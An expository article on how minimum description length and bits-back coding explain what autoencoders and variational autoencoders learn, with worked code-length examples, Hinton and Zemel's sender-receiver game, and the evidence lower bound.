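# Minimum description length and variational bounds as explanations of what unsupervised neural networks learn

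## Codes, hidden variables and the three costs of describing data

An unsupervised neural network learns the structure shared by unlabeled data, such as a few thousand images without captions. Minimum description length (MDL) is a statistical principle that ranks explanations of data by how briefly they allow someone to write the data down. In the 1990s, Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, and Richard Zemel, at the Salk Institute, used MDL to explain what a network with a hidden layer learns. In their account, the hidden layer holds a short description of each input, and training makes the whole description shorter. The Helmholtz machine and the variational autoencoder, two kinds of network that learn to generate data resembling their training set, have objectives of the same form.

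The account uses a little information theory, mainly the fact that probabilities and code lengths are interchangeable, since an outcome with probability p has an ideal code length of −log₂ p bits.

### Probabilities as code lengths

A code gives every possible outcome its own string of bits, called a codeword. For example, four outcomes A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a stream of bits into codewords without separators. More probable outcomes get shorter codewords, so the average length is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all the codewords had the same length. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) extended the theory of communication to cover such savings.

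In the example, an outcome of probability p takes exactly −log₂ p bits. A codeword of ℓ bits rules out every longer string that starts with it, which is a fraction 2^−ℓ of all strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality). Probabilities add up to 1, so setting 2^−ℓ equal to p for every outcome uses all the strings available. Conversely, any set of code lengths that satisfies the inequality can serve as a set of probabilities. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this the most important observation of his tutorial. It is still the usual starting point, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states the same equivalence, up to rounding. Rounding hardly matters because a sender who codes a long sequence as a single outcome loses at most one bit in total, so theorists allow fractional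 bits and ignore the codewords.

Three quantities follow.

- **Entropy** is the average cost when the code fits the probabilities: Σ p log₂(1/p), or 1.75 bits above.
- **Cross-entropy** is the average cost when outcomes follow one distribution, P, and the code fits another, Q: Σ p log₂(1/q). The code that spends 2 bits on everything fits a uniform Q, and its cross-entropy is 2 bits.
- **Relative entropy**, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the difference between the two: Σ p log₂(p/q). It counts the extra bits due to using the wrong code, here 0.25. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree.

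Grünwald connects this to learning with the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A code designed for a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time uses about 0.72 bits per digit, or 7,200 bits in all. Fair coin tosses could not be shortened this way. The code is shorter because it uses a regularity in the data, and in this sense compressing data amounts to learning about them. The code has to be chosen before anyone sees the data, because otherwise the observed sequence could simply be given the codeword "1". A sender can use the biased-coin code without believing that a coin, or any other particular process, produced the data.

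### What a real number costs

The inputs to a neural network are usually real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits. The way round this in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* is to divide the continuum into many small regions and treat each one as a discrete outcome. Call the width of a region t. If sender and receiver have agreed on a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ is large compared with t, then the probability of the region around x is roughly its width times the height of the curve. Minus the logarithm of that product is the cost of sending x:

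−log t + ½ log 2πσ² + x²/2σ²

With natural logarithms the formula gives the code length in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For σ = 1, t = 0.01 and x = 1, the three terms are 6.64, 1.33 and 0.72 bits, a total of 8.69. A value of x = 3 takes 14.46 bits because it is further from the mean.

The first term accounts for the precision t to which each value is recorded. Halving t adds one bit to every value under every model, so the term cancels when two models describe the same data to the same precision. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares coding schemes at equal precision in this way. As the spread of the Gaussian increases, the second term grows and the third shrinks. Over a whole data set, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the variance of the data. People often drop the first term, which amounts to setting t = 1. The calculated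 code length of a tightly clustered variable can then be negative, because it leaves out the bits needed to record the values to their actual precision.

### Hidden variables

Suppose some measurements fall into two equally common clusters, centred at 0 and 10, each with standard deviation 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and coding values with it at precision 0.01 takes 11.04 bits per value on average. A sender can reduce this to 9.69 bits by first naming the cluster, which takes 1 bit, and then sending the distance from its centre, which takes 8.69 bits on average.

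The cluster label is a *hidden variable*, which many papers call a latent variable, because nobody observed it but it helps to explain the values. The *encoder*, called the recognition model in older papers, is the rule that assigns a label to each value. The *decoder* turns a label into a prediction of the value, in this case the centre of the cluster. The *prior* is the distribution over labels that both parties agree on before seeing any value, here 50% for each label. Together, the prior and decoder form a generative model, because we can produce data by drawing a label from the prior and then drawing a value around the matching centre.

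Adding a label doesn't always shorten the description. If the centres move to −1 and 1, the clusters overlap heavily. Naming the nearer centre and then the distance from it now takes about 9.45 bits, while a single Gaussian over everything takes only 9.19. A value near zero fits either cluster about equally well, so part of the bit that names one of them is wasted. Choosing the label at random can recover the wasted part through a method called *bits-back*, which the next section derives.

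In an *autoencoder*, the kind of network that Hinton and Zemel studied, the activities of the hidden layer serve as the label. The layers before the hidden layer are the encoder, and the layers after it are the decoder.

### The principle and the game

Explanations were judged by the length of the message they permit before the idea was used in neural networks. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best way to sort things into classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measurements. The message first describes the classes. For each thing, it then names a class and gives the thing's deviations from the class average, using the Gaussian code length above. They tried a program on 217 seal skulls from six species, with some 30 measurements of each skull and no information about sex or place of capture. It found seven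 classes, which matched fairly closely the male and female groups of the species with adequate samples. It did not separate *A. pusillus* from *A. doriferus*, whose skulls Wallace and Boulton could hardly tell apart themselves.

The program had to determine the number of classes itself. Adding classes always shortens the records of individual skulls, but each class needs its own description, so the total length is lowest at an intermediate number of classes.

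Wallace's approach became known as minimum message length. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, reached a close relative of it mostly on his own, starting from time series: choose the number of parameters and their values so that the series takes the fewest digits to write down. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit that paper with the term MDL. In its simplest, two-part form the principle is to pick the hypothesis H that minimises

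L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data with its help. Fitting a curve to points shows the trade. A polynomial of high degree can pass through every point but takes many bits to specify, while a straight line is cheap and leaves large errors to send.

The shortest possible description of the data is the shortest computer program that prints the data. The length of that program is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the data, which no algorithm can compute in general. MDL instead uses a restricted family of codes whose lengths are computable, so it will miss some regularities.

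A common objection is that this makes simplicity arbitrary, since changing the code can make a complicated hypothesis look simple. Grünwald partly agrees. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, he sees only one reasonable choice of L(D|H), which is −log P(D|H). The code for hypotheses has no such natural choice, and much of the later theory was developed to remove that freedom. Another common objection is that the world is not simple. Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. His reply seems right to me for statistics, where more data lets the method choose richer models. But a practical worry remains for neural networks, because somebody still has to choose the prior over hidden variables, and that choice affects which descriptions are short.

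*Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1994) applies the minimum description length principle to autoencoders through a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender has a set of training inputs and must communicate them to the receiver to within precision t. The sender may study the whole set before sending anything.

1. The sender transmits the decoder's weights, once.
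2. For each input, the sender runs the encoder and transmits the resulting hidden activities.
3. The receiver runs the decoder on those activities to get an approximate input.
4. The sender transmits the residual, meaning the difference between the true input and the approximation, and the receiver adds it on.

Each kind of message has its own cost. The *model cost* is the bits for the decoder's weights. The *code cost* (or representation cost) is the bits for the hidden activities, −log π(h) for a hidden state h with prior probability π(h). The *reconstruction cost* is the bits for the residual. For an input with k components and a squared error of d², the code and reconstruction costs add up to

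−log π(h) − k log t + (k/2) log 2πσ² + d²/2σ²

The encoder's weights do not appear in the bill, because a receiver who only decodes has no use for them.

No message is actually sent. In a fuller account, *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, Hinton and Zemel (1996) call the game "only a device" for deriving an objective. They want a good model of the data, and the total message length gives them a quantity that training can reduce. The sender's side of the game translates directly into a training procedure, which back-propagates the derivatives of the reconstruction cost from the output units and adds the derivatives of the code cost at the hidden layer.

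*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this game, with message length as the measure, to study why very large networks do well on new data. The sender, Alice, transmits labels to a receiver, Bob, who already has the inputs. In the unsupervised case, the sender transmits the inputs themselves.

Hinton and Zemel leave out the model cost. They argue that the model is described only once, so with enough data its cost per input becomes negligible. Wallace and Boulton had similarly found that their class descriptions grow at most with the logarithm of the number of things. But as the seal skulls show, without the model cost the objective provides no point at which to stop adding classes or hidden units. Methods for measuring the description length of a network's weights come later.

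### Two familiar methods as incomplete bills

Hinton and Zemel noticed that many unsupervised methods then used for neural networks were variations on principal components analysis or vector quantization. Both minimise description length with some of the costs left out.

*Principal components analysis* (PCA) finds the few directions along which the data vary most and describes each input by its position along them. The game reduces to PCA if we ignore the model cost and the bits needed to send the hidden activities, allow only m hidden units, and make all the units linear. That leaves only the reconstruction cost. With σ fixed in advance, the only part of that cost that varies is d²/2σ², so minimising it means minimising squared error. A linear autoencoder trained this way learns hidden units whose weights span the same space as the first m principal components.

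PCA does not count the bits needed to describe the hidden activities. Each activity is a real number, so the number of bits depends on how precisely it is specified. Leaving these bits out would be absurd without a cap on the number of hidden units. A linear network with as many hidden units as input components could copy its input with zero error, and the bits needed to describe its activities would still not be counted.

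*Vector quantization*, also known as clustering or competitive learning, replaces each input with the nearest of m stored vectors. In the network version the hidden units compete, and the winner takes the value 1 while the rest take 0. Identifying the winner takes at most log₂ m bits on average, which is 8 bits for 256 units, and fewer if some units win more often than others. If we again ignore the model cost and treat the code cost as capped, only squared error remains. Wallace and Boulton had made nearly the same observation about clustering by squared distance, which fits their kind of class model if one assumes that all classes are equally common and that every attribute has the same spread in every class.

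PCA and vector quantization have opposite weaknesses. PCA is *distributed*, meaning that every hidden unit contributes to every description, so the number of distinguishable descriptions grows exponentially with the number of units. But it is linear, so if the data lie on a circle, PCA needs two numbers to identify each point, even though one angle would do, because no straight direction follows the curve. Vector quantization is highly nonlinear, since the stored vectors can sit anywhere, including around a circle. But it is *local*, meaning that one unit has to represent the whole input, so carrying N bits about the input takes at least 2^N units. Twenty bits would take more than a million units, whereas twenty binary units would be enough if they could switch on in any combination.

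Hinton and Zemel's 1996 account includes a toy problem in which each input has two halves and each half is one of 13 binary patterns, which makes 169 combinations. A vector quantizer needs 169 units to reproduce them all exactly, and it has no unit for a combination missing from its training data. Hinton and Zemel trained a network with two separate pools of 15 units, with one winning unit in each pool. Each pool specialised in one half of the input, with 13 units representing the 13 patterns and the other two unused. The code and reconstruction costs together almost exactly equalled the entropy of the data, which is 7.4 bits if all combinations are equally common. The network also reconstructed a combination that Hinton and Zemel had withheld from training, with a squared error of 0.00.

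With 30 independent on-off units in place of the two pools, the network still found the 26 patterns, but its code was longer than necessary. Because the units are independent, the code cannot use the fact that only one pattern occurs in each half, so it must also encode the absence of each of the other twelve. By the formula for code length, this adds 12 × log₂(13/12), or about 1.4 bits, for each half.

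Their other test used 200 small images, 8 by 12 pixels, of smooth curves drawn through five points at random heights. These are the costs on new images of the same kind:

| Hidden layer | Code cost | Reconstruction cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool of 24 competing units | 4 bits | 36 bits | 40 bits |
| Four pools of 6 units | 7 bits | 18 bits | 25 bits |

Both networks choose their units at random, so the code costs are given after subtracting the bits recovered through bits-back coding. With the same number of units, using three more bits for the code reduces the residual cost by 18 bits. Each of the four pools learned the height of one segment of the curve. A linear network with 24 units, performing a version of PCA, had a slightly lower reconstruction cost than the four pools but a much higher code cost, as expected, because the method ignores the bits needed to describe its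 activities.

The comparison between the two rows is fair because both networks have 24 units feeding 96 pixels. But both totals are too low for a finite dataset, because assuming unlimited data leaves out the bits needed to describe the model. Each network has 2,304 decoder weights. Even at one bit per weight, describing them would add more than 11 bits per image when shared among 200 training images.

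The four pools combine the strengths of the two older methods because they are both nonlinear and distributed, but they make encoding much harder. A vector quantizer with 24 units has 24 candidate descriptions to compare for each image, while four pools of six units have 6⁴, or 1,296. Each additional pool of six multiplies that number by six, so a network of any useful size cannot check them all.

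## Why choosing codes at random can save bits

A sender wastes bits by specifying one hidden state when others would do nearly as well, such as when a value lies between two overlapping clusters. *Bits-back coding* recovers these bits by using other data, which the sender has to transmit anyway, to choose the state.

### How a choice can carry data

The argument has four steps.

1. An input has several usable codewords. In an autoencoder, every hidden state h supplies one: the sender transmits h and then the residual that h leaves. The length of the codeword, ℓ(h), is the code cost plus the reconstruction cost.
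2. The sender also has an unrelated file to transmit, and its bits look like fair coin tosses because nothing can compress it further. The next bits of this file decide which codeword the sender uses.
3. The receiver decodes the input, which any of the codewords would identify. Knowing the input, the receiver can compute the probabilities with which the sender chose. These probabilities, together with the codeword that arrived, reveal the bits of the file that led to the choice.
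4. The sender doesn't have to transmit those bits again, so they count as a refund on the cost of the input. On average, the refund equals the entropy of the choice.

Consider an input with two codewords, one of 3 bits and one of 4. A sender who always uses the shorter one sends 3 bits. Suppose instead that the next bit of the file picks the codeword. The sender then uses the longer codeword half the time, which raises the average length to 3.5 bits. But the receiver can recover that bit of the file from the choice of codeword, so the input takes a net 2.5 bits, half a bit less than if the sender always used the shorter codeword.

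Choosing the shorter codeword more often works slightly better than choosing evenly. The sender can make uneven choices by running a decoder on random bits. With the code 0, 10, 110, 111 for the outcomes A, B, C and D, random bits decode into A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Encoding those outcomes again gives back the same bits. Flamich and Hill (2026) call this invertible sampling in *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling*. An outcome of probability q uses −log₂ q bits of the file, so the average number of bits recovered is the entropy of the choice. Codes for long sequences do nearly the same for probabilities that are not powers of a half, such as 2/3 and 1/3.

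| How the sender chooses | Average length | Refund | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 3-bit codeword | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each codeword half the time | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| The 3-bit codeword 2/3 of the time | 3.333 | 0.918 | 2.415 |

### The cheapest way to choose

No other choice beats the last row. Let q(h) be the probability that the sender uses the codeword for h. The average length is E = Σ q(h) ℓ(h), the refund is H = Σ q(h) log₂(1/q(h)), and the net cost is

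F = E − H = Σ q(h) [ℓ(h) + log₂ q(h)]

To find the smallest F, add up 2^−ℓ(h) over all the codewords, call the sum Z, and define b(h) = 2^−ℓ(h)/Z. These b(h) are probabilities, since they add up to 1. Each length is then ℓ(h) = −log₂ b(h) − log₂ Z, and substituting this into F gives

F = Σ q(h) log₂(q(h)/b(h)) − log₂ Z

The sum is the relative entropy between q and b, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two agree. The sender should therefore choose with probabilities b(h), and the minimum is

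F* = −log₂ Σ 2^−ℓ(h)

With codewords of 3 and 4 bits, Z is 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16, the best probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and F* is −log₂(3/16), or 2.415 bits. At these probabilities, both codewords have the same net length. The short one takes 3 bits and gives back 0.585, while the long one takes 4 and gives back 1.585. If either had a smaller net length, the sender could reduce the average by using it more.

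F is called the *free energy* because it has the form of the Helmholtz free energy in physics, which at temperature 1 is a system's average energy minus its entropy. Codeword length corresponds to energy, and b is the Boltzmann distribution, in which each extra bit of length halves the probability.

The saving comes from using the strings reserved for all of an input's codewords. A 3-bit codeword takes up an eighth of all possible strings and a 4-bit codeword a sixteenth, so an input with both codewords has 3/16 of the strings reserved for it. A single codeword with that share would ideally be 2.415 bits long. A sender who always picks the shorter codeword leaves the other one's share unused. The saving over the shortest codeword is at most log₂ of the number of codewords, which is one bit for two codewords.

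For a model with hidden variables, 2^−ℓ(h) is the probability that the model draws h from the prior and then produces the input x. Summing over all h gives p(x), the total probability of x. The Boltzmann distribution is therefore the *posterior*, the model's distribution over hidden states given the input, and F* is −log₂ p(x), the ideal code length for x.

In the earlier example of overlapping clusters at −1 and 1, naming the nearer centre took 9.45 bits per value, while a single Gaussian took only 9.19. If the sender instead draws the label from the posterior, the average message grows to 9.69 bits, because values are sometimes assigned to the farther centre. But the receiver recovers an average of 0.51 bits from the random choice of label, so the net length is 9.18 bits, just below the single Gaussian. The two-cluster model is therefore the better model, and it looked worse only because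 always naming the nearer centre wastes bits.

With two clusters, the sender could skip the hidden variable and code each value directly with p(x). Hinton and Zemel concede that this makes bits-back coding needlessly complicated for any mixture of Gaussians. Direct coding becomes infeasible when many hidden variables act together, because 60 binary variables have 2^60 joint states, too many to sum over for every input. Bits-back coding only has to draw one state and compute the code length using that state. The exact posterior is usually infeasible to compute too, but the argument still works with any other q, except that the expected message is longer by the relative entropy term above.

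### From overlapping classes to hidden layers

Chris Wallace found the trick while trying to correct a bias in the classification program that had sorted the seal skulls. Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, trace it to a 1986 paper by Wallace. The original program put each thing entirely into its most probable class. When two classes overlap, this exaggerates the distance between their averages and understates their spread. For instance, if we take a large sample from the clusters centred at −1 and 1 and split it at zero, the two halves have averages of about −1.17 and 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.80 instead of 1. Assigning each value to a class at random, according to the posterior, removes the distortion. Wallace (1991), in *Classification by minimum-message-length inference*, presented the method as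 a "novel coding trick" that could help with many other problems.

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the name "bits-back", which came later than the idea, to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp, who applied the idea to the weights of a network in 1993. Their paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, describes how to send a weight that is known only roughly, as a Gaussian distribution Q. The sender uses random bits to draw a value w from Q, to within a tolerance t, and codes it with a prior P. This takes −log t − log P(w) bits, which is a lot because t is tiny. But the draw used −log t − log Q(w) random bits, and the receiver recovers all of them. Subtracting the recovered bits cancels the tolerance, and the average net length is the relative entropy between Q and P.

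Hinton and Zemel then applied the argument to hidden activities instead of weights. The same cancellation determines how many bits a real-valued activity takes, a problem that principal components analysis had avoided. Suppose the prior for an activity is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. At a precision of 0.001, sending the activity takes 12.02 bits on average, but the receiver gets 8.69 bits back, so the net length is 3.33 bits. Recording the activity ten times more precisely adds 3.32 bits to both figures, so the net length stays the same. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025) still uses this quantity, under the name "bits-back coding bitrate", to measure each hidden variable of a variational autoencoder.

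In *Efficient stochastic source coding* (1997), Frey and Hinton measured how many bits the refund saves on real data, using a network of binary variables that gives every input 2^60 possible codewords. They chose among the codewords with a tractable approximation to the Boltzmann distribution. Bits-back coding nearly halved the number of bits compared with picking the shortest codeword for each input. For a distributed code like this one, the length of the shortest codewords therefore greatly overestimates the number of bits needed.

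### Is the refund real?

Hinton and Zemel called the argument "slightly baroque". Choosing codes at random saves bits only if it makes the combined message shorter. Otherwise, the input's code only looks short because we subtract the bits of somebody else's file that it carries. An example from Flamich and Hill lets us count the saving in whole bits. The Hamming code, which engineers use to correct transmission errors, has 16 codewords of 7 bits. Every 7-bit string either is a codeword or differs from exactly one codeword in a single bit, so each codeword has a family of eight strings. To transmit one of the 16 codewords, a sender can use three bits of the file to pick a string from its family and then send that string. The receiver corrects the error, if there is one, to find the codeword, and recovers the three bits from the error's position or its absence. The seven bits sent have delivered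 three bits of the file and one of 16 equally likely codewords, so the codeword accounts for 4 bits, exactly log₂ 16.

A more practical objection is that the sender may have no other file to transmit. Frey's solution, also from 1997, was to chain the images together, using the compressed form of each image to choose the hidden state for the next. Only the first image then needs bits from outside. But according to James Townsend's thesis, *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021), Frey demonstrated his coder only on 8×8 binary images, and it did not work well with arithmetic coding, the standard method for coding long sequences at close to their ideal length. Arithmetic coding decodes symbols in the order they were encoded, but a chain must be decoded starting from the last image, because that image holds the bits of the one before it. Frey's workaround typically added 2 to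 32 bits per image.

Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding*, removed this cost by switching to asymmetric numeral systems, a coding method that works like a stack of plates, where the last symbol in is the first one out. To add an image x to the stack, the sender

1. decodes bits from the top of the stack into a hidden state h, using the encoder's distribution q(h|x), which shortens the stack by −log₂ q(h|x) bits,
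2. encodes the image with the decoder's distribution given h, which lengthens the stack by −log₂ p(x|h) bits,
3. encodes h with the prior, which lengthens it by −log₂ π(h) bits.

The receiver reverses the steps: take h off the stack, take x off, then put back the bits that had selected h. On average, each image lengthens the stack by its free energy. Townsend and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compressed the images held back for testing. In bits per pixel, the results were:

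| Images | Free energy | Bits-back file | bz2 | PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Greyscale | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.79 |

The file sizes were within about 1% of the free energy. Part of the remaining difference arises because the bits in a chain are not perfectly random. They come from encoding earlier hidden states with the prior, and they would be perfectly random only if the hidden states, taken over all the images, followed the prior exactly. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues put the effect of these "dirty bits" at typically less than 1% in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (2021).

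Starting the chain took about 400 bits, a negligible 0.04 bits for each of the 10,000 test images. But a single black-and-white image takes only about 149 bits at the measured rate, so coding one alone would take nearly 550 bits, including the starting bits. That is not far below the 784 bits of its raw pixels. *Proteus* (2026), a paper on compressing laser scans, also says that bits-back coding suits only whole datasets unless the starting bits come from another source.

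The receiver needs the encoder's distribution to recover the random bits used to choose each code, but the sender transmits the decoder's weights and not the encoder's. Hinton and Zemel explain in a footnote that the receiver can first reconstruct the entire training set, using only the decoder and the prior, and then rerun the sender's learning procedure to obtain the same encoder. Hinton and van Camp had already used this method for weights, and they add that if learning starts from random weights, bits-back coding can transmit those too without increasing the net message length. The rerun would have to match the original exactly, because the receiver would recover the wrong bits with a slightly different encoder.

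This solution fails when images are sent in a chain, because the receiver decodes the last image first and needs the encoder to recover the image before it, long before the training set is complete. Townsend and colleagues assume that both sides already have the encoder. Hinton and Zemel's conclusion that only the decoder has to be simple therefore holds when the recovered bits are a separate file, but not when they encode other images in the chain.

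The measured rates also don't include the bits needed to send the networks. The encoder and decoder for the black-and-white digits together have about 170,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, they would take 2.7 million bits, more than the 1.5 million for the compressed test set. Like Hinton and Zemel, Townsend and colleagues rely on sending the networks once and spreading those bits over more data.

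Later versions of the method compressed better. *Bit-Swap* (2019) extended it to models with several layers of hidden variables. Ruan and colleagues reduced the loss from an inexact posterior by drawing several candidate hidden states and favouring those that explain the input best. As the number of candidates grows, the net code length approaches −log₂ p(x). A naive version would need starting bits for every candidate, so they derived all the candidates from one shared random number. They report savings of 2% to 19%.

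Gergely Flamich's thesis, *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), describes using this method to compress large language models. In some of these models, rotating certain weight matrices doesn't change what the model computes. A sender can use bits from other data to choose the rotation and recover those bits later, which reduces the storage for the weights by up to 5–7%.

### What a file size leaves open

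With these coders, real files achieve the length given by the objective, free energy, so a network that lowers it on average makes the files shorter. This doesn't establish what features the network learns. Townsend and colleagues measured file sizes but did not examine what the hidden variables responded to. Their coder would also run on an untrained network, but the files would be longer.

Two networks can produce files of the same length while their hidden variables stand for different things. Suppose an image contains a vertical stroke half the time and, independently, a horizontal stroke half the time. In the first network, one variable records whether the vertical stroke is present and another records whether the horizontal stroke is present. The second network differs only in that its first variable records whether exactly one of the strokes is present, and its decoder is adapted to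 make the same predictions. In both networks, the variables are independent and their four joint states are equally likely. If the encoders use the exact posterior, every message has the same length in both. The first network could give a shorter total description only if the network itself takes fewer bits to describe, or if a limited encoder can represent its posterior more accurately.

Neural networks can also compress data well without hidden variables of this kind. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) lists two main ways to compress data losslessly with neural networks. Models with hidden variables use bits-back coding. Autoregressive models, such as large language models, predict each symbol from the ones before it, so they have no hidden variables to transmit and no bits to recover.

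### Random codes without a second file

A newer family of methods, *relative entropy coding*, does not need the second file. The sender and receiver agree on the starting point of a random number generator and use it to produce the same long list of hidden states drawn from the prior. The sender goes down the list and accepts or rejects each entry, with probabilities set so that the accepted state follows the encoder's distribution exactly. The sender then transmits only that state's position in the list. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) surveys these methods and compares them to a secret message spelled by pointing to letters in a book that both parties own.

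Suppose the encoder's distribution is uniform over a region that holds 1/1024 of the prior's probability. The sender has to try 1,024 entries on average to find one that fits, and writing down its position takes roughly 10 bits. Ten bits is also the relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior. Bits-back coding has the same net code length after subtracting the bits the receiver recovers, but here the sender transmits only about 10 bits to begin with, even for a single input.

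The method needs a few extra bits because the position in the list must be encoded. If hidden states carry I bits of information about the inputs on average, no such method can use fewer than I bits, and Flamich and Hill cite a general scheme that needs at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 4 bits. For some encoders, the logarithmic term is unavoidable. For one class of encoders, the input determines which hidden states are possible but not how probable each possible one is. Flamich and Hill show that combining the list with bits-back coding makes the term negligible over long sequences for this class.

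Time is a far bigger obstacle. The sender must try at least 2^I entries on average, and Flamich and Gündüz note that no method that selects from such a list can do better in general. Sending 20 bits therefore takes about a million tries or more. Fast methods exist for special cases, such as a single hidden variable whose distribution has one peak. The sender and receiver must also keep their random number generators synchronized, because a single mismatch corrupts everything that follows. For now the main applications are in lossy compression, where the receiver accepts an approximation and the sender never transmits the residual. *Flux as a Codec* (2026) describes a method that sends a noisy version of an image this way and has an image-generating model on the receiver's side fill in the rest.

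## The variational bound and what it does to learning

In bits-back coding, the net message length equals −log₂ p(x) only if the sender draws hidden states from the exact posterior. A neural network's encoder usually returns some other distribution, which makes the message longer. Training shortens the whole message, including these extra bits, so it can favour a decoder that fits the data slightly worse if the encoder can match that decoder's posterior more closely.

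### The evidence lower bound

Write q(h|x) for the encoder's distribution and p(x, h) for the probability that the generative model draws h from the prior and then produces x. The codeword for h is −log₂ p(x, h) bits long, so the free energy is

F(x) = Σ q(h|x) log₂ [q(h|x) / p(x, h)]

The joint probability p(x, h) is equal to p(x) p(h|x), where p(h|x) is the posterior. Substituting this and taking p(x) out of the sum gives

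F(x) = −log₂ p(x) + Σ q(h|x) log₂ [q(h|x) / p(h|x)]

The sum is the relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the posterior, also called the *variational gap*. It is never negative, so F(x) is never below −log₂ p(x), and −F(x) is never above log₂ p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence for a model, so −F(x) is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising the free energy.

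We can check this with the earlier example, in which an input has codewords of 3 and 4 bits with posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the sender chooses evenly between them, the gap is ½ log₂(3/4) + ½ log₂(3/2), or 0.085 bits, which is the difference between the net description length of 2.5 bits and the minimum of 2.415. If the sender always uses the shorter codeword, the gap is log₂(3/2), or 0.585 bits.

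Training groups the terms of F(x) differently, as the expected code length of x given the hidden state plus the relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The second term is the code length of the hidden state minus the bits recovered. A program can estimate both terms from a hidden state drawn from the encoder, without knowing p(x) or the posterior. The gap between F(x) and −log p(x) remains unknown, because calculating it requires p(x).

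### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Computing the posterior over many hidden variables requires a sum over too many joint states. The sum would be easy if it split into a separate sum for each variable, but variables that are independent under the prior usually become dependent under the posterior. Suppose either of two units, a and b, can account for a dark spot in an image. Learning that a is on makes b less likely to be on, because a already accounts for the spot. This effect is called *explaining away*. In general, a posterior over n binary units takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify.

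Most encoders therefore return a *factorial* distribution, which treats the hidden variables as independent once the input is known and can be specified with only n numbers. Suppose there are two hidden units, a and b. The codewords "a on, b off" and "a off, b on" each take 4 bits, while both on or both off takes 20 bits. A sender who can choose evenly between the two short codewords achieves a net length of 3 bits. A factorial distribution can't produce this even choice, because two independent choices would sometimes turn on both units or neither. The best factorial encoder almost always returns the same short codeword, for a net length of about 4 bits, so the gap is about 1 bit.

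An encoder like this still gives a usable objective. If training reduces the average free energy to 25 bits, the ideal code length under the model averages at most 25 bits, however poor the encoder is. Improvements to the encoder and decoder both reduce the free energy, so they can't undo each other in an endless cycle. Hinton and Zemel describe this approach as using a suboptimal code to make the computation tractable.

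### Factorial vector quantization

The networks with several pools of competing units are called *factorial vector quantizers*. For each input, the encoder gives every unit a probability, and the probabilities within a pool add up to 1. The sender draws one winner from each pool independently, and the decoder adds up the winners' outgoing weights to get the reconstruction. With four pools of six units, the encoder returns 24 probabilities instead of one for each of the 1,296 possible combinations of winners.

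Hinton and Zemel could calculate the expected squared reconstruction error exactly, without sampling a winner from each pool. With linear output units, the expected squared error of a pixel is the squared error of its average reconstruction plus the variance added by the random choices. Because the choices in different pools are independent, their variances add. Suppose a single pool has two equally likely units, with weights of 0 and 1 to a pixel whose true value is 1. The average reconstruction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25, and the variance adds another 0.25. The total is 0.5, which is correct because the reconstruction is off by 1 half the time and exact the other half.

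On the inputs made of two halves, the network with 30 on-off units kept 26 of them and used 5.09 bits per half, 1.39 more than the 3.70 needed to name one of 13 patterns. The extra bits come from the prior. If 13 independent units are each on a thirteenth of the time, exactly one of them is on in only 38% of cases, and log₂(1/0.38) is about 1.39. The other 62% of the prior's probability goes to inputs that never occur. The extra bits are not a variational gap, because each input has essentially one good hidden state and a factorial encoder can therefore match the posterior.

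On the images of smooth curves, four pools of six units needed 15 bits fewer than one pool of 24. Much of this improvement comes from dividing the image into parts. Hinton and Zemel trained four separate quantizers, each on its own vertical slice of the image, and these needed only 5 bits more than the four jointly trained pools. The remaining saving comes from training the pools together, which lets them blend neighbouring segments of the curve smoothly.

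The split between net code length and reconstruction error changes during training. At first the hidden states are unrelated to the inputs, and the encoder returns almost the same high-entropy distribution for every image. The bits recovered from the random choice of hidden states then nearly cancel the bits used to send them, so almost all the remaining bits describe the reconstruction error. The random choices also add variance to the output, which the network limits by keeping the decoder's weights small. Once the hidden states begin to capture regularities, using very different, low-entropy distributions for different images saves more bits on reconstruction than it adds to the net code length.

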